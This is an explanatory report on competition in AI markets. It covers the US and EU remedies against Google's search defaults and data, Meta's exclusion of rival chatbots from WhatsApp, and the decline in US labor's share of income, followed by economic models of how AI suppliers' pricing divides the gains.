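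The contracts covered about half of all US searches. Another 20% came through Google Chrome browsers that users had downloaded themselves, which left rivals about 30% to compete for. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), the court treated the contracts as exclusive in practice even where they did not formally forbid other search engines.

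In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. US law allows a company to have a monopoly, but not to exclude competitors in order to keep it. Mehta found that the contracts making Google the default search engine had denied rivals both users and the data users generate, and had discouraged investment in new search engines. He also found that the contracts had let Google raise advertising prices without fear of competition, and that it used some of the profit to pay for more default contracts.

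Google replied that it already had 80% of searches before the period in question and had simply built the best product. Mehta agreed that it was the best but found that the contracts had still contributed significantly to the monopoly. Google's share had grown to 89% by 2020.

AI had changed the case by the time the court considered remedies in 2025. No witness at the first trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. The government asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell Chrome and to ban nearly all payments for default placement. He refused both requests in September 2025. He found the link between Google's illegal conduct and its dominance too weak to justify a sale, and thought Chrome would work badly without Google's systems.

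In the example, if Google could not pay, the phone maker might still keep it as the default to avoid annoying customers, and Google would save $1.2 billion a year. Mehta expected a ban on payments to give Google a similar windfall, worth tens of billions of dollars from Apple's contract alone. He also feared that a ban would hurt browser developers that depend on the payments. He conceded that continued payments could keep the market frozen, but hoped that well-funded AI companies would be able to bid against Google, and said he might reconsider.

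The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered in December, limits how Google can use search and Android to promote its AI products. Google may not require a phone maker to install Gemini in order to get the Play Store, Android's main source of apps. It also may not make payments conditional on a phone maker refusing a rival's chatbot. It may still pay to make Gemini or its search engine the default, but each agreement must end within a year, so competitors can bid again.

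The judgment, which lasts six years, also requires Google to share data with "qualified competitors", which must meet security standards and show that they plan to compete in or with search. AI developers can qualify. Qualified competitors can get a list of the pages in Google's index, with details such as when Google last visited each one, but must copy the pages themselves. Google must also give them records of searches and clicks at least twice. For five years they can buy Google's search results to show their own users, at first for up to 40% of their US queries.

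Google does not have to share the data it uses to train Gemini, because Mehta saw little evidence that search data made Gemini better than its rivals. The judgment also covers only AI products whose main functions include answering general questions. Google (2025) had argued in a brief that the government's proposed definition was too broad. The narrower definition probably leaves out many AI features inside office software, so the judgment does little about the bundling described above.

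An economist who testified for Google argued that sharing data would weaken its incentive to improve, since competitors would share the benefit. Mehta thought competition from AI would keep Google investing, and he excluded its ranking methods from the order. Vaheesan (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, that Google broke the law and kept its most powerful competitive weapons. The learning curve suggests that the shared data could help a small search engine considerably, but the data will not help it outbid Google for default placement, which is why the payments are at the center of the appeals.

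### The appeals and the European order

Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and states appealed the remedies in February (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding. It also argues that Mehta went too far by entitling AI companies to its data (Reuters, *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, 2026). The states want Google banned from paying to be the default. Without a ban, they say, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

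Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), so a decision is unlikely before 2027. Data sharing has been slow to start. In May, Mehta declined to suspend the requirement during the appeal, partly because sharing was still months away (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026).

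The European Commission went further in July 2026, when it ordered Google under the Digital Markets Act to share anonymized search data with rival search engines and with chatbots that search the web (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). Recipients will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. Google had wanted to remove more than 90% of the distinct queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). That would have excluded most of the rare queries, which competitors need most.

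Licensing is due to begin in January 2027. Buyers must pass external audits, but DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, complains that nobody will audit Google's reported costs, on which the prices depend (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). Google challenged the order in court in late September, citing privacy, and asked the court to suspend it (The News International, 2026, *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*).

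### Which assistants a platform admits

A platform's owner can also refuse to admit a competitor. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to exclude companies whose main product is a general AI chatbot. Meta AI, its own assistant, stayed in the app. OpenAI, which said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp, withdrew it in January 2026, when the new terms took effect. Microsoft withdrew Copilot too.

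Meta argued that it had built the service for businesses to talk to their customers, that chatbots overloaded it, and that people could reach the chatbots in many other ways. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in December 2025. In February 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta was abusing a dominant position. Meta then offered to allow rival chatbots on the service in Europe for a year, for a fee.

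A fee can exclude rivals almost as effectively as a ban. At 5 cents a message, a user who exchanged ten messages a day would cost a rival chatbot's developer $15 a month, most of the price of a typical subscription. Meta AI does not pay this fee. Meta can legitimately charge for the cost of carrying the messages, so whether the fee is fair depends on how far it exceeds that cost.

Apple has used its control of the iPhone to buy a model cheaply. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Gemini. Press reports put the price at about $1 billion a year. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. The payments are for different things, but both fit the rule that profit goes to whoever is hardest to replace. Apple could have bought a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but Google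 had no equally easy way to reach most iPhone owners.

Under the Gemini agreement, Google gets a large customer and Apple keeps control of what its users see. Other developers lose the chance to supply the iPhone's built-in assistant, though they can still offer apps. The US limits on default payments may not apply, because Apple is paying Google.

### ChatGPT's growth without a default

ChatGPT is the strongest evidence that a developer can reach users without an incumbent's help. It had an estimated 100 million users two months after its release in November 2022, when no phone or browser offered it as a default. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US chatbot market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT handled 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini 140 million. Meta AI handled just over 200 million, although Meta had put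 it in front of billions of people on WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook.

Chatbots may have begun to take users from Google even where it is the default search engine. An Apple executive testified that searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's US searches rose by 1.5% to 2% after it began to show AI-written summaries above its results.

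OpenAI had some help from established companies. Microsoft financed it, and since late 2024 Apple's Siri has been able to pass questions to ChatGPT. But most of its early growth came from people who looked for the product themselves because nothing similar was available. Defaults have more influence when products are alike, since few people will change a setting for a small improvement. Google says the Gemini app's monthly users rose from about 400 million in spring 2025 to more than 750 million by the end of the year. Gemini's models improved during those months and the app also reached more devices, so either could explain the growth.

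Assistants that act for their users will depend more than chatbots do on the companies that control phone operating systems. Anyone can open ChatGPT in a browser, but an assistant that reads messages, books a taxi and responds to a spoken command needs permission from the operating system. The Commission's July order therefore also covers 11 features of Android (The News International's *Google ordered to open search data to AI rivals under EU rules* (2026)). MediaPost's *Google Ordered By EU Commission To Share Anonymized Search Data* (2026) reports that Google must give rival assistants the same access to these features as Gemini has. The US judgment lets phone makers install a competing chatbot, but it does not require Google to give that chatbot equal access to Android.

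## Market concentration and the fall in labor's share of income

Chip shortages, cloud contracts and default settings help determine which companies profit from AI. Market power may also affect how companies and workers divide income. American workers' share of income has fallen since about 2000, long before AI became a large business. Economists disagree about how much of the fall market power caused.

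### Two measures of the labor share

The labor share is the fraction of output or income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. In US businesses other than farms, it fell from 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, September 2026). The share hovered around 63% in the late 20th century, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post by New York Fed economists on Liberty Street Economics. It dropped sharply in the financial crisis of 2008, held steady in the 2010s and fell again after the pandemic.

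In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a share of 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, which it described as the lowest since the series began in 1947. It is a record even though it is above 52.8%, because the Bureau had revised its earlier figures using new data on pay and output. The revised indexes imply about 53.4% for the second quarter. Revisions of this size are normal. For the first quarter of 2026, *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites a share of 54.1%, Crosby gives 53.7%, and the latest indexes imply 54.0%. The 63.9% for 2000 also comes from an older publication, so the 11-point fall since then is approximate.

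A second measure of labor's share divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the total income earned in the country. This share fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, while corporate profits rose from 7.2% to 11.7% of income, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). A year later, labor's share was 49.6%, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that workers will probably receive less than half of income for 2026 as a whole, which has not happened in any other year since 1929.

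The two measures differ because the Bureau leaves out government, nonprofits and households, and counts part of what self-employed people earn as pay for their labor. In a hypothetical economy with an income of $100, businesses produce $77, pay their employees $38 of it, and have self-employed owners whose work is worth $3. Government and nonprofits produce $16 and pay $12 of it to employees. The other $7 is the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which includes no wages. Labor's share is then 53% by the Bureau's method ($41 out of $77) and 50% by the income method ($50 out of $100).

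Pay can rise while labor's share of income falls. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, from the newsletter econjared, calculates the percentage change in the labor share as the growth of hourly pay minus inflation and productivity growth. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 4.5%, the prices of business output 4.1% and productivity 2.1%, so the labor share should have fallen by 1.7%. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) page shows an official fall of 1.6%, or about 0.9 percentage points. Hourly pay still rose 1.0% faster than consumer prices.

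### How a markup reduces labor's share

Suppose a firm can hire as many hours of work as it wants at a wage w, and one more hour adds MPL units to its output. Producing one more unit then costs w/MPL. The markup m is the price P divided by this marginal cost:

m = P × MPL / w

The output elasticity of labor, e, is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more labor. If L is hours worked and Q is output, e = MPL × L / Q. The labor share is the wage bill divided by the value of output, wL / PQ. Replacing w with P × MPL / m gives

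labor share = e / m

If e is 0.75, workers receive 75% of output when firms sell at marginal cost and 62.5% when the markup is 1.2. The formula assumes that firms have no power over wages. An employer with few competitors for staff can pay less, which lowers the share further.

In a 2020 paper that Akimitsu summarizes, Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that the average markup of US listed companies rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in the mid-2010s. If e stayed at 0.75, that rise would have cut the labor share from 62% to 47%. The 62% is close to the 1980s average of 62.4% given by S&P Global (2026). But the Bureau's indexes imply a labor share of about 56.5% for 2017, so the actual fall was about 6 points, not 15. A rise in the markup from 1.21 to 1.33 would have produced a fall of that size.

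The mismatch grows if the calculation allows for materials. The estimated markups apply to sales, but the formula describes value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. For example, a product might cost $100 to make, of which $60 is for materials, $30 for labor and $10 for capital. At a markup of 1.21, it sells for $121, value added is $61, and labor receives 49% of that. At 1.61, it sells for $161, value added is $101, and labor receives 30%, so the predicted fall is now 19 points.

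Part of the mismatch probably comes from how the estimate averages companies. It weights each company by its share of sales, and Akimitsu notes that most of the increase came from companies with the highest markups. If two companies each have sales of $100, and one sells at cost while the other sells at three times cost, their average markup is 2. If three-quarters of costs go to workers, that average would imply a labor share of 37.5%. But the companies together spend $133, so workers receive $100 of the $200 in sales, a true share of 50%.

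Another problem is that De Loecker and co-authors inferred marginal cost from companies' reported cost of goods sold, which usually excludes research and marketing. A company with $100 of sales might at first spend $80 on production and $10 on researchers and sales staff, then later spend $60 on production and $30 on those staff. Its sales divided by production costs would rise from 1.25 to 1.67, even though its profit stayed at $10 and its workers might have received as much as before. Many technology companies have shifted their spending in this direction. Markups may well have risen, but the labor data are hard to reconcile with an economy-wide rise from 1.21 to 1.61.

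### Superstar firms

Market power is one of several possible causes of the fall in labor's share of income. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) also lists new technology, globalization, weaker unions and an aging population.

David Autor and four co-authors proposed in 2020 that the labor share fell because a few very productive "superstar" firms had taken a larger part of the market. Such firms tend to pay out a smaller share of their income in wages, because they have higher markups and spread the cost of head-office staff over more sales. Suppose the superstars in an industry pay 40% of value added to workers and other firms pay 70%. If the superstars' share of the industry's value added grows from 20% to 50%, its labor share falls from 64% to 55%, even though each firm still pays workers the same percentage.

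Autor and co-authors used the US economic censuses from 1982 to 2012, which cover nearly all firms in six broad sectors. They measured the share of sales that went to the largest firms in each industry and compared its growth with the change in labor's share. Concentration rose in most sectors, and the labor share fell most where concentration rose most. Most of the fall came from sales moving to firms that already had low labor shares, while the typical firm's labor share changed little.

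The New York Fed economists' work fits this account. They compared the share of output that goes to wages in 1999–2004, 2007–2012 and 2019–2024, and found that nearly all of the decline happened within the 14 sectors they studied, rather than through a shift of output to sectors with low labor shares, such as manufacturing. If sales moved from small shops to a giant retailer, their data would show a decline within retail. But the data would show the same thing if every shop paid its workers a smaller share, so they can't be used to tell the two apart.

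A superstar firm that grew by being better than its competitors resembles the low-cost firms in Syverson's second model, where tougher competition raises concentration. The labor share can fall in this case too, but breaking up such a firm would send its sales back to less productive firms, so it would help workers much less than breaking up a firm that had excluded its competitors.

### Pure profit

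If companies were replacing workers with machines, the income labor lost should go to the machines' owners as payment for using them. Simcha Barkai checked whether this happened in US nonfinancial corporations between 1984 and 2014. He estimated their annual cost of capital by multiplying the capital's value by the sum of investors' required rate of return and the depreciation rate. The value added that remained after wages and this cost was pure profit, which is close to economic rent.

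For example, a company with value added of $400 pays $240 in wages and has $1,000 of capital that costs 12% a year. Labor receives 60% of value added, capital receives 30%, and the remaining 10% is pure profit. If interest rates fall until capital costs 9% a year, and wages fall to $220, labor receives 55%, capital receives 22.5%, and pure profit rises to 22.5%.

Barkai found the same pattern in the data, with labor's and capital's shares of income falling together while pure profits rose. Akimitsu reads this as evidence of higher markups rather than a switch from workers to machines.

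The method's weakness is that any error in the cost of capital becomes an error in profit. Investors may have required a higher return than Barkai assumed. Companies also own valuable things that statisticians record poorly, such as brands, customer databases and know-how. If the company in the example had $500 of such capital, $45 of its $90 of pure profit would be an ordinary return on it.

Profits have continued to outgrow pay. The technology think tank ITIF calculates that after-tax corporate profits rose 113% between early 2015 and early 2026, compared with 68% for wages and salaries. ITIF sees little cause for alarm because it welcomes the growth in profits that companies keep for investment. But retained profits still belong to shareholders, so ITIF's point about how companies use the money does not show that workers received it.

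### Cheaper capital and the elasticity of substitution

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman argued in 2014 that labor's share fell because computers and other equipment had become much cheaper, so companies used more equipment and less labor. This explanation doesn't depend on market power. They compared dozens of countries and found that the labor share had usually fallen more where the price of investment goods had fallen more. By their estimate, cheaper equipment explained about half of the global decline. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of developing economies, dates the start of that decline to the early 1980s.

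Whether cheaper capital lowers labor's share depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, usually written σ. This is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of capital to labor when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor. If σ is 1, the extra capital exactly offsets the lower price, and the split of income stays the same. Labor's share falls only if σ is above 1, because companies then buy enough extra capital that their spending on it rises relative to wages.

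The table starts from an economy in which labor receives 60% and halves the price of capital relative to labor.

| σ | Ratio of capital to labor | Labor share afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as high | 68% |
| 0.92 | 1.89 times as high | 61% |
| 1 | 2 times as high | 60% |
| 1.25 | 2.38 times as high | 56% |

Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated σ at about 1.25. Autor and Kausik found 0.92 for the United States, using data from 1954 to 2019, and 0.72 for 11 other rich countries together. They note that estimates in other studies range from 0.5 to 1.5. If their US figure is right, cheaper capital would have raised labor's share slightly, so something else must explain its fall.

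Machines can also lower labor's share by taking over tasks that only people could do before. In the markup formula, this reduces e. It doesn't require capital in general to become cheaper, so it can happen even when σ is below 1.

Estimates from past equipment may also be a poor guide to AI. A crane needs a driver, but an AI agent that processes insurance claims might need no clerk, so it could be a much closer substitute for labor. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a modeling study, assumes that σ between workers and AI is above 1. In its main example, 10% more AI capital lowers labor's share by about 1%, but wages still rise because output grows faster than the share shrinks. That result follows from the assumed value of σ, which nobody has yet measured reliably for AI.

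How a fall in labor's share affects wages depends on its cause. If a company produces $100,000 of output per worker and pays 60% of it to workers, each receives $60,000. Automation that lowers the share to 55% but raises output per worker to $115,000 gives the remaining workers $63,250 each. If a higher markup lowers the share to 55% without raising output, each worker receives $55,000. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling share contributed about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, but their method assumes competitive markets. They would expect a fall caused by market power to reduce wages directly.

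### Housing, intellectual property and business owners

Part of the measured fall may come from how statisticians classify income. For example, as homes become more valuable, the rent that owners in effect pay themselves becomes a larger part of national income, so labor's share falls even if no employer pays less. Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that housing accounted for most of the long-run rise in capital's share of income after depreciation in large rich countries. This objection applies to the measure based on gross domestic income, but it has much less force against the Bureau's measure, which excludes owner-occupied homes and has also fallen steeply.

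Intellectual property affects both measures. US statisticians used to treat a company's research as a running cost, but since 2013 they have counted it as investment, as they already did for software. Suppose a company has value added of $100 and pays $60 to production workers and $10 to researchers. Labor's share was 70% under the old rule. The research now counts as an extra $10 of output that belongs to the company's owners, so labor's share is $70 out of $110, or 64%.

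Statisticians also applied the new rule to past years, so the change in method did not cause a sudden drop. But as companies spend more on research, labor's share falls faster under the new rule than it would have under the old one. Some economists attribute the entire US decline to the new rule. Others reply that research creates an asset and that its owners collect the income. Spending by AI developers will make the choice of rule more important.

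Tax law has also caused some pay to be counted as profit. After a reform in 1986, many doctors, lawyers and consultants gained by organizing their firms as "pass-through" businesses, whose profits are taxed only as the owners' personal income. Much of what these owners earn by working now appears in the statistics as profit. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) estimates that changes in business form account for a third of the fall in the corporate labor share between 1978 and 2017. Most of the paper's corrections concern medium-sized service firms, so superstar firms and manufacturing explain a larger part of the remaining fall.

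### National and local concentration

The case for market power also depends on how researchers measure concentration. Gustavo Grullon and co-authors found that more than three-quarters of US industries had become more concentrated since the late 1990s, with higher margins and no gain in efficiency. According to Akimitsu, Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and co-authors found that concentration rose nationally but fell locally between 1990 and 2014.

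Both trends can happen at once. For example, suppose 100 towns of equal size each have two independent shops that split local sales equally. The HHI is 5,000 in each town and 50 nationally. If a national chain then opens a shop in every town and takes a third of the sales, equally from both existing shops, the HHI falls to about 3,300 in each town because customers have another choice, but rises to about 1,130 nationally.

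C. Lanier Benkard and co-authors reached a similar result for products. They defined narrow markets, as an antitrust agency would, and found that the median HHI declined between 1994 and 2019. A large company can increase its share of a broad industry by entering more product markets, and each entry gives buyers of that product another seller.

These findings weaken the claim that American consumers generally face less competition than before. They do less to weaken the superstar account, because a national chain with a low labor share reduces the country's labor share wherever it takes sales from independent shops, even if prices fall. The findings also have little bearing on AI suppliers, which sell accelerators and cloud services nationally or worldwide, so a buyer in a small town has the same few suppliers as one in New York.

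### Whether AI helps large firms grow

If large firms gain more from using AI than small ones, they could become the next superstars, even in industries unrelated to computing. Large firms have adopted AI faster so far. A Census Bureau survey for November 2025 to January 2026 found that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment, according to *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*.

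In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) used the share of a company's job advertisements that mentioned AI skills as a proxy for its AI adoption. For just under 90 industries, they compared growth in this share with changes in the concentration and markups of listed companies. The table gives the change associated with an increase in AI adoption one standard deviation above average.

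| | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | +8 points | no clear change |
| HHI | +30% | no clear change |
| Average markup | +5% | +4% |

Firooz and colleagues explain the change between the two periods with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. Suppose AI costs a firm $1 million a year and reduces its other costs by 2%. Only firms whose other costs exceed $50 million a year then save money by adopting it. If better AI saves 4%, the large firms that already use it cut their costs further and take sales from the rest. But the threshold also falls to $25 million, so some smaller firms adopt AI and win sales back.

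In the model, the first effect is stronger until about 15% of firms use AI. Beyond that point, the second is stronger and concentration begins to fall. The United States was at about 18%, which suggests that wider use will now reduce concentration. However, the margin is too narrow to rely on, because a slightly different estimate of the fixed cost could move the turning point above 18%.

If adoption spreads because AI itself becomes cheaper or better, firms in the model keep part of the saving and their markups continue to rise. Labor's share could then fall even as industries become less concentrated.

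The data show which industries changed together, but not what caused the change. Firooz and colleagues describe the paper as an incomplete draft. Job advertisements probably understate small firms' adoption of AI in recent years, because a small firm that buys ready-made chatbot subscriptions may never advertise for AI skills. The markups compare sales with the cost of goods sold, so they have the same weakness as the estimates by De Loecker and co-authors.

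### AI's part in the decline since 2025

AI can't have caused most of the fall since 2000, because the labor share was already down to about 56.5% in 2017 and 54.5% at the end of 2024. *I don’t think there’s a floor* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, who attributes the recent productivity gains mainly to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. The New York Fed economists found that the decline after the pandemic resembled those after earlier recessions.

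The following figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' November release, and the growth rates are annualized. The labor shares before the last quarter are calculated from the bureau's indexes.

| Quarter | Labor share | Hourly pay | Productivity | Prices of business output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 53.9% | +4.6% | +4.5% | +3.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 54.1% | +6.0% | +1.2% | +3.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 54.0% | +5.1% | +1.4% | +4.2% |
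| Q2 2026 | 53.4% | +4.0% | +2.1% | +7.0% |
| Q3 2026 | 53.0% | +2.9% | +3.6% | +2.0% |

All of the year's decline came in the last two quarters, about two-thirds of it in the second quarter of 2026. Productivity grew at an ordinary rate that quarter, but prices jumped during a period of oil-driven inflation and pay did not keep up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in September that profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations had risen at a 43% annual rate. Faster productivity growth explains most of the third-quarter fall. AI may have contributed to that faster growth, but one quarter is weak evidence, and productivity grew 2.1% over the full year, about the average since 1947.

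Studies have found that AI has had only small effects on employment. Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025) reports that Goldman Sachs economists thought in November 2025 that AI was not responsible for the weak labor market. *The Jobs AI is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt*, a summary of other Goldman research, reports an estimate that AI reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month over a year. That adds up to 192,000 jobs, or roughly 0.12% of US payroll employment. If those workers would have earned average pay and output was the same without them, the lost jobs lowered labor's share by about 0.06 percentage points, a small part of the 0.9-point fall.

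*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compared occupations that mainly carry out tasks with those that mainly judge results. If AI were replacing workers, the first group should have shrunk faster in industries that use more AI, but it did not between 2022 and 2025. However, the data end before the labor share's latest fall, and at the level of broad sectors, AI use is so closely correlated with cloud use that researchers can't separate their effects.

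The profits of AI suppliers may have lowered labor's share of income more than the replacement of workers has. Nvidia's operating profit was $77.5 billion in its latest quarter, and its revenue had doubled in a year. If its margin was about the same a year earlier, its profit rose by about $39 billion a quarter, or $157 billion a year. US nonfarm businesses produce about $24 trillion a year, so this increase is about 0.65% of their output. Adding that much profit without adding any wages would lower the labor share by about 0.35 percentage points.

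This is the most that Nvidia could have contributed, and the true figure is probably lower. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the national accounts may record part of the profit on them abroad. Much of the spending on AI servers also adds nothing to US output, because the country imports them. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers had reached an annual rate of $450 billion, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. But the calculation leaves out every other American supplier of AI equipment.

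Nvidia's profit reduces labor's share of income only as long as investment in data centers continues. If cloud companies cut their orders, that profit would shrink and labor's share would recover slightly, but workers AI had replaced would not automatically get their jobs back.

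## How AI pricing and share ownership divide the gains

Workers are also customers, so a fall in labor's share of income won't necessarily make them poorer if AI makes the things they buy much cheaper. Prices will fall less if AI suppliers charge more, and the gains from those higher charges go to the suppliers' owners, who for most countries are abroad.

### A task that AI does for 20 instead of 100

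Suppose a firm pays a worker 100 to do a task, and a foreign supplier's AI can do it at a cost of 20. Firms compete, so they pass any saving on to their customers. The displaced worker finds another job that produces 60 and pays 60. The table compares a fee just above the supplier's cost with a fee just below the old wage.

| Gain or loss per task | Fee of 21 | Fee of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | +79 | +1 |
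| Displaced worker | −40 | −40 |
| Country as a whole | +39 | −39 |
| Foreign supplier | +1 | +79 |
| World | +40 | +40 |

The world gains 40 at either fee, because the worker's new job adds 60 of output and the AI uses up 20. The fee only determines who gets the gain. The country breaks even at a fee of 60, since it pays the fee abroad and gains what the worker produces in the new job.

The supplier may not be able to keep charging 99. A firm adopts AI only if the fee is lower than the cost it saves, which is 100 at first. Once every firm has adopted, displaced workers will accept 60, so the supplier can't charge more than that without giving firms a reason to drop the AI and hire them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) use the term "adoption frontier" for the highest fees at which firms still adopt AI, and they account for this fall in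 wages when they calculate it.

The fee can stay above 60 if going back to human workers is expensive. Athey and Scott Morton warn that a country may lose skills and organizations that are costly to rebuild, which would weaken its position in bargaining over the price of AI. If returning to human workers cost a firm an extra 39 per task, the supplier could charge 99 again.

### Double harm

Athey and Scott Morton model a small country that imports all its AI from one foreign supplier. Firms in one sector, such as insurance, can use AI, while firms in another, such as restaurants and care homes, cannot. Insurers that adopt AI keep some skilled workers but no longer need less-skilled workers. The displaced workers move to restaurants and care homes, where each additional worker adds less output than the one before, so their wages fall.

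The supplier charges each insurer an access fee, plus a usage fee for each unit of work. The usage fee raises the cost of every policy an insurer sells. The access fee raises each insurer's fixed costs, so fewer insurers survive and customers have less choice.

Displaced workers can then suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call double harm. For example, a worker who earned $1,000 a week in insurance might earn $800 in a restaurant. If cheap AI lowers the prices this worker pays by 10%, the $800 buys what $889 used to buy. If the AI supplier then raises its fees until prices are only 1% below their original level, the $800 buys what $808 used to.

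Insurers in the model either use AI or don't, so a moderate increase in the fee raises prices without restoring any jobs. In standard theory, by contrast, the higher fee would help this worker, because firms would use less of the technology and hire people back.

Double harm is possible in the model but not certain. A higher fee also shrinks the insurance sector, and some of its skilled workers move to the other sector, where they can raise less-skilled workers' productivity and pay. Displaced workers lose overall only if prices rise by more than their pay. This is more likely when households spend a large part of their income on products made with AI, and when skilled and less-skilled workers can easily do each other's jobs.

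*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) reaches a different result because firms in its model use both AI and people for the same work. The wage of replaceable workers must then equal the price of AI, so a monopolist that keeps AI expensive also keeps those wages up. This model fits jobs that firms hand over to AI gradually, while Athey and Scott Morton's fits jobs that firms automate all at once. Monopoly still reduces total output in Jackson and Kanik's model, so a government that taxed and redistributed income could make all workers better off under competition than under monopoly.

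### Why a cap on one fee may not help

Suppose AI would save an insurer $100 on each of 10,000 tasks a year, or $1 million before fees. The supplier charges $60 per task and $350,000 for access, a total of $950,000, which leaves the insurer $50,000. If the government caps the per-task fee at $20, the supplier can raise the access fee to $750,000 and still collect $950,000.

The cap can even do harm. An insurer with 9,000 tasks would gain $10,000 a year from AI before the cap and lose $30,000 a year after it, because firms of every size pay the same access fee. Athey and Scott Morton therefore recommend regulating both fees.

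They express the effect of AI on a country's real income, W, as the product of three terms:

W₁/W₀ = (c₀/c₁)^α × (F/(F + A))^(α/(s − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)^(1 + α/(s − 1))

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark values without and with AI. In the sector that uses AI, c is the cost of producing one more unit, including the usage fee, and F is a firm's fixed cost, excluding the access fee A. The sector's share of household spending is α, and s measures how readily customers switch between its firms. Y is national income before adjusting for the prices and variety of the sector's products. The three terms represent cheaper production, the access fee's effect on variety, and the change in income.

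Suppose α is 0.5, s is 3, and the access fee equals the firm's other fixed cost. If wages have not changed, the highest usage fee that firms will accept leaves their unit cost 29% lower than without AI. Cheaper production then multiplies real income by 1.19, but reduced variety multiplies it by 0.84, so the two effects cancel out. If national income also falls by 5%, because fees go abroad and displaced workers earn less, the country is 6% worse off. A fall in wages would reduce the loss slightly, since the supplier would have to charge less to stop firms from returning to human workers.

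### How realistic the assumptions are

The assumption that profits leave the economy fits countries without AI companies. Athey and Scott Morton suggest it may also roughly describe a country where few people share in domestic firms' profits. In the task example, if the supplier's owners lived in the country, the country would gain 40 at either fee. But at a fee of 99, the owners would gain 79, while customers and the displaced worker would together lose 39.

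Rent can leave an importing country even if the AI developer makes no profit, because part of the AI's running cost of 20 in the example may go to Nvidia or SK Hynix as rent.

Whether the country gains or loses depends as much on how productive displaced workers are in their new jobs as on the fee. If the new job in the example produced 110, the country would gain at any fee firms would pay. If it produced only 10, the country would lose even at a fee of 21. Some countries could also lose without importing any AI, because AI lowers the world price of services they export, such as call center work.

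The assumption of a single supplier fits the AI market of late 2026 least well, though it is more plausible for work that only the best models can do. Small countries may also have fewer suppliers to choose from than large ones, since not every developer will adapt its products to their languages and laws.

### What a developer with a social mandate should charge

A monopolist does not always charge the most that customers would pay, because a lower price may bring in enough extra business to earn more. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, rearrange the usual pricing rule for a monopolist and add a term, M, for social aims:

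(P − MC)/P = M/ε

P, MC and ε again stand for price, marginal cost and the elasticity of demand. A developer that wants only profit sets M at 1. Concern for customers lowers M, and the price equals marginal cost when M is 0. Concern for displaced workers raises M, because more expensive AI replaces fewer of them.

Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 US occupations. For each one, they assumed that a monopolist's AI does the work at half the cost of a person and that demand for the work has an elasticity of 3. The table converts their results into prices for a task that costs 100 when a person does it and 50 when AI does it.

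| Aim | Price at first | Price in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 66 | 75 |
| Profit and public welfare | about 58 | 60 |
| Profit, welfare and stable jobs | 67 for low-paid work, 58 for high-paid | 60 |
| Welfare and stable jobs, set by a public planner | 54 for low-paid work, about 50 for high-paid | 50 |

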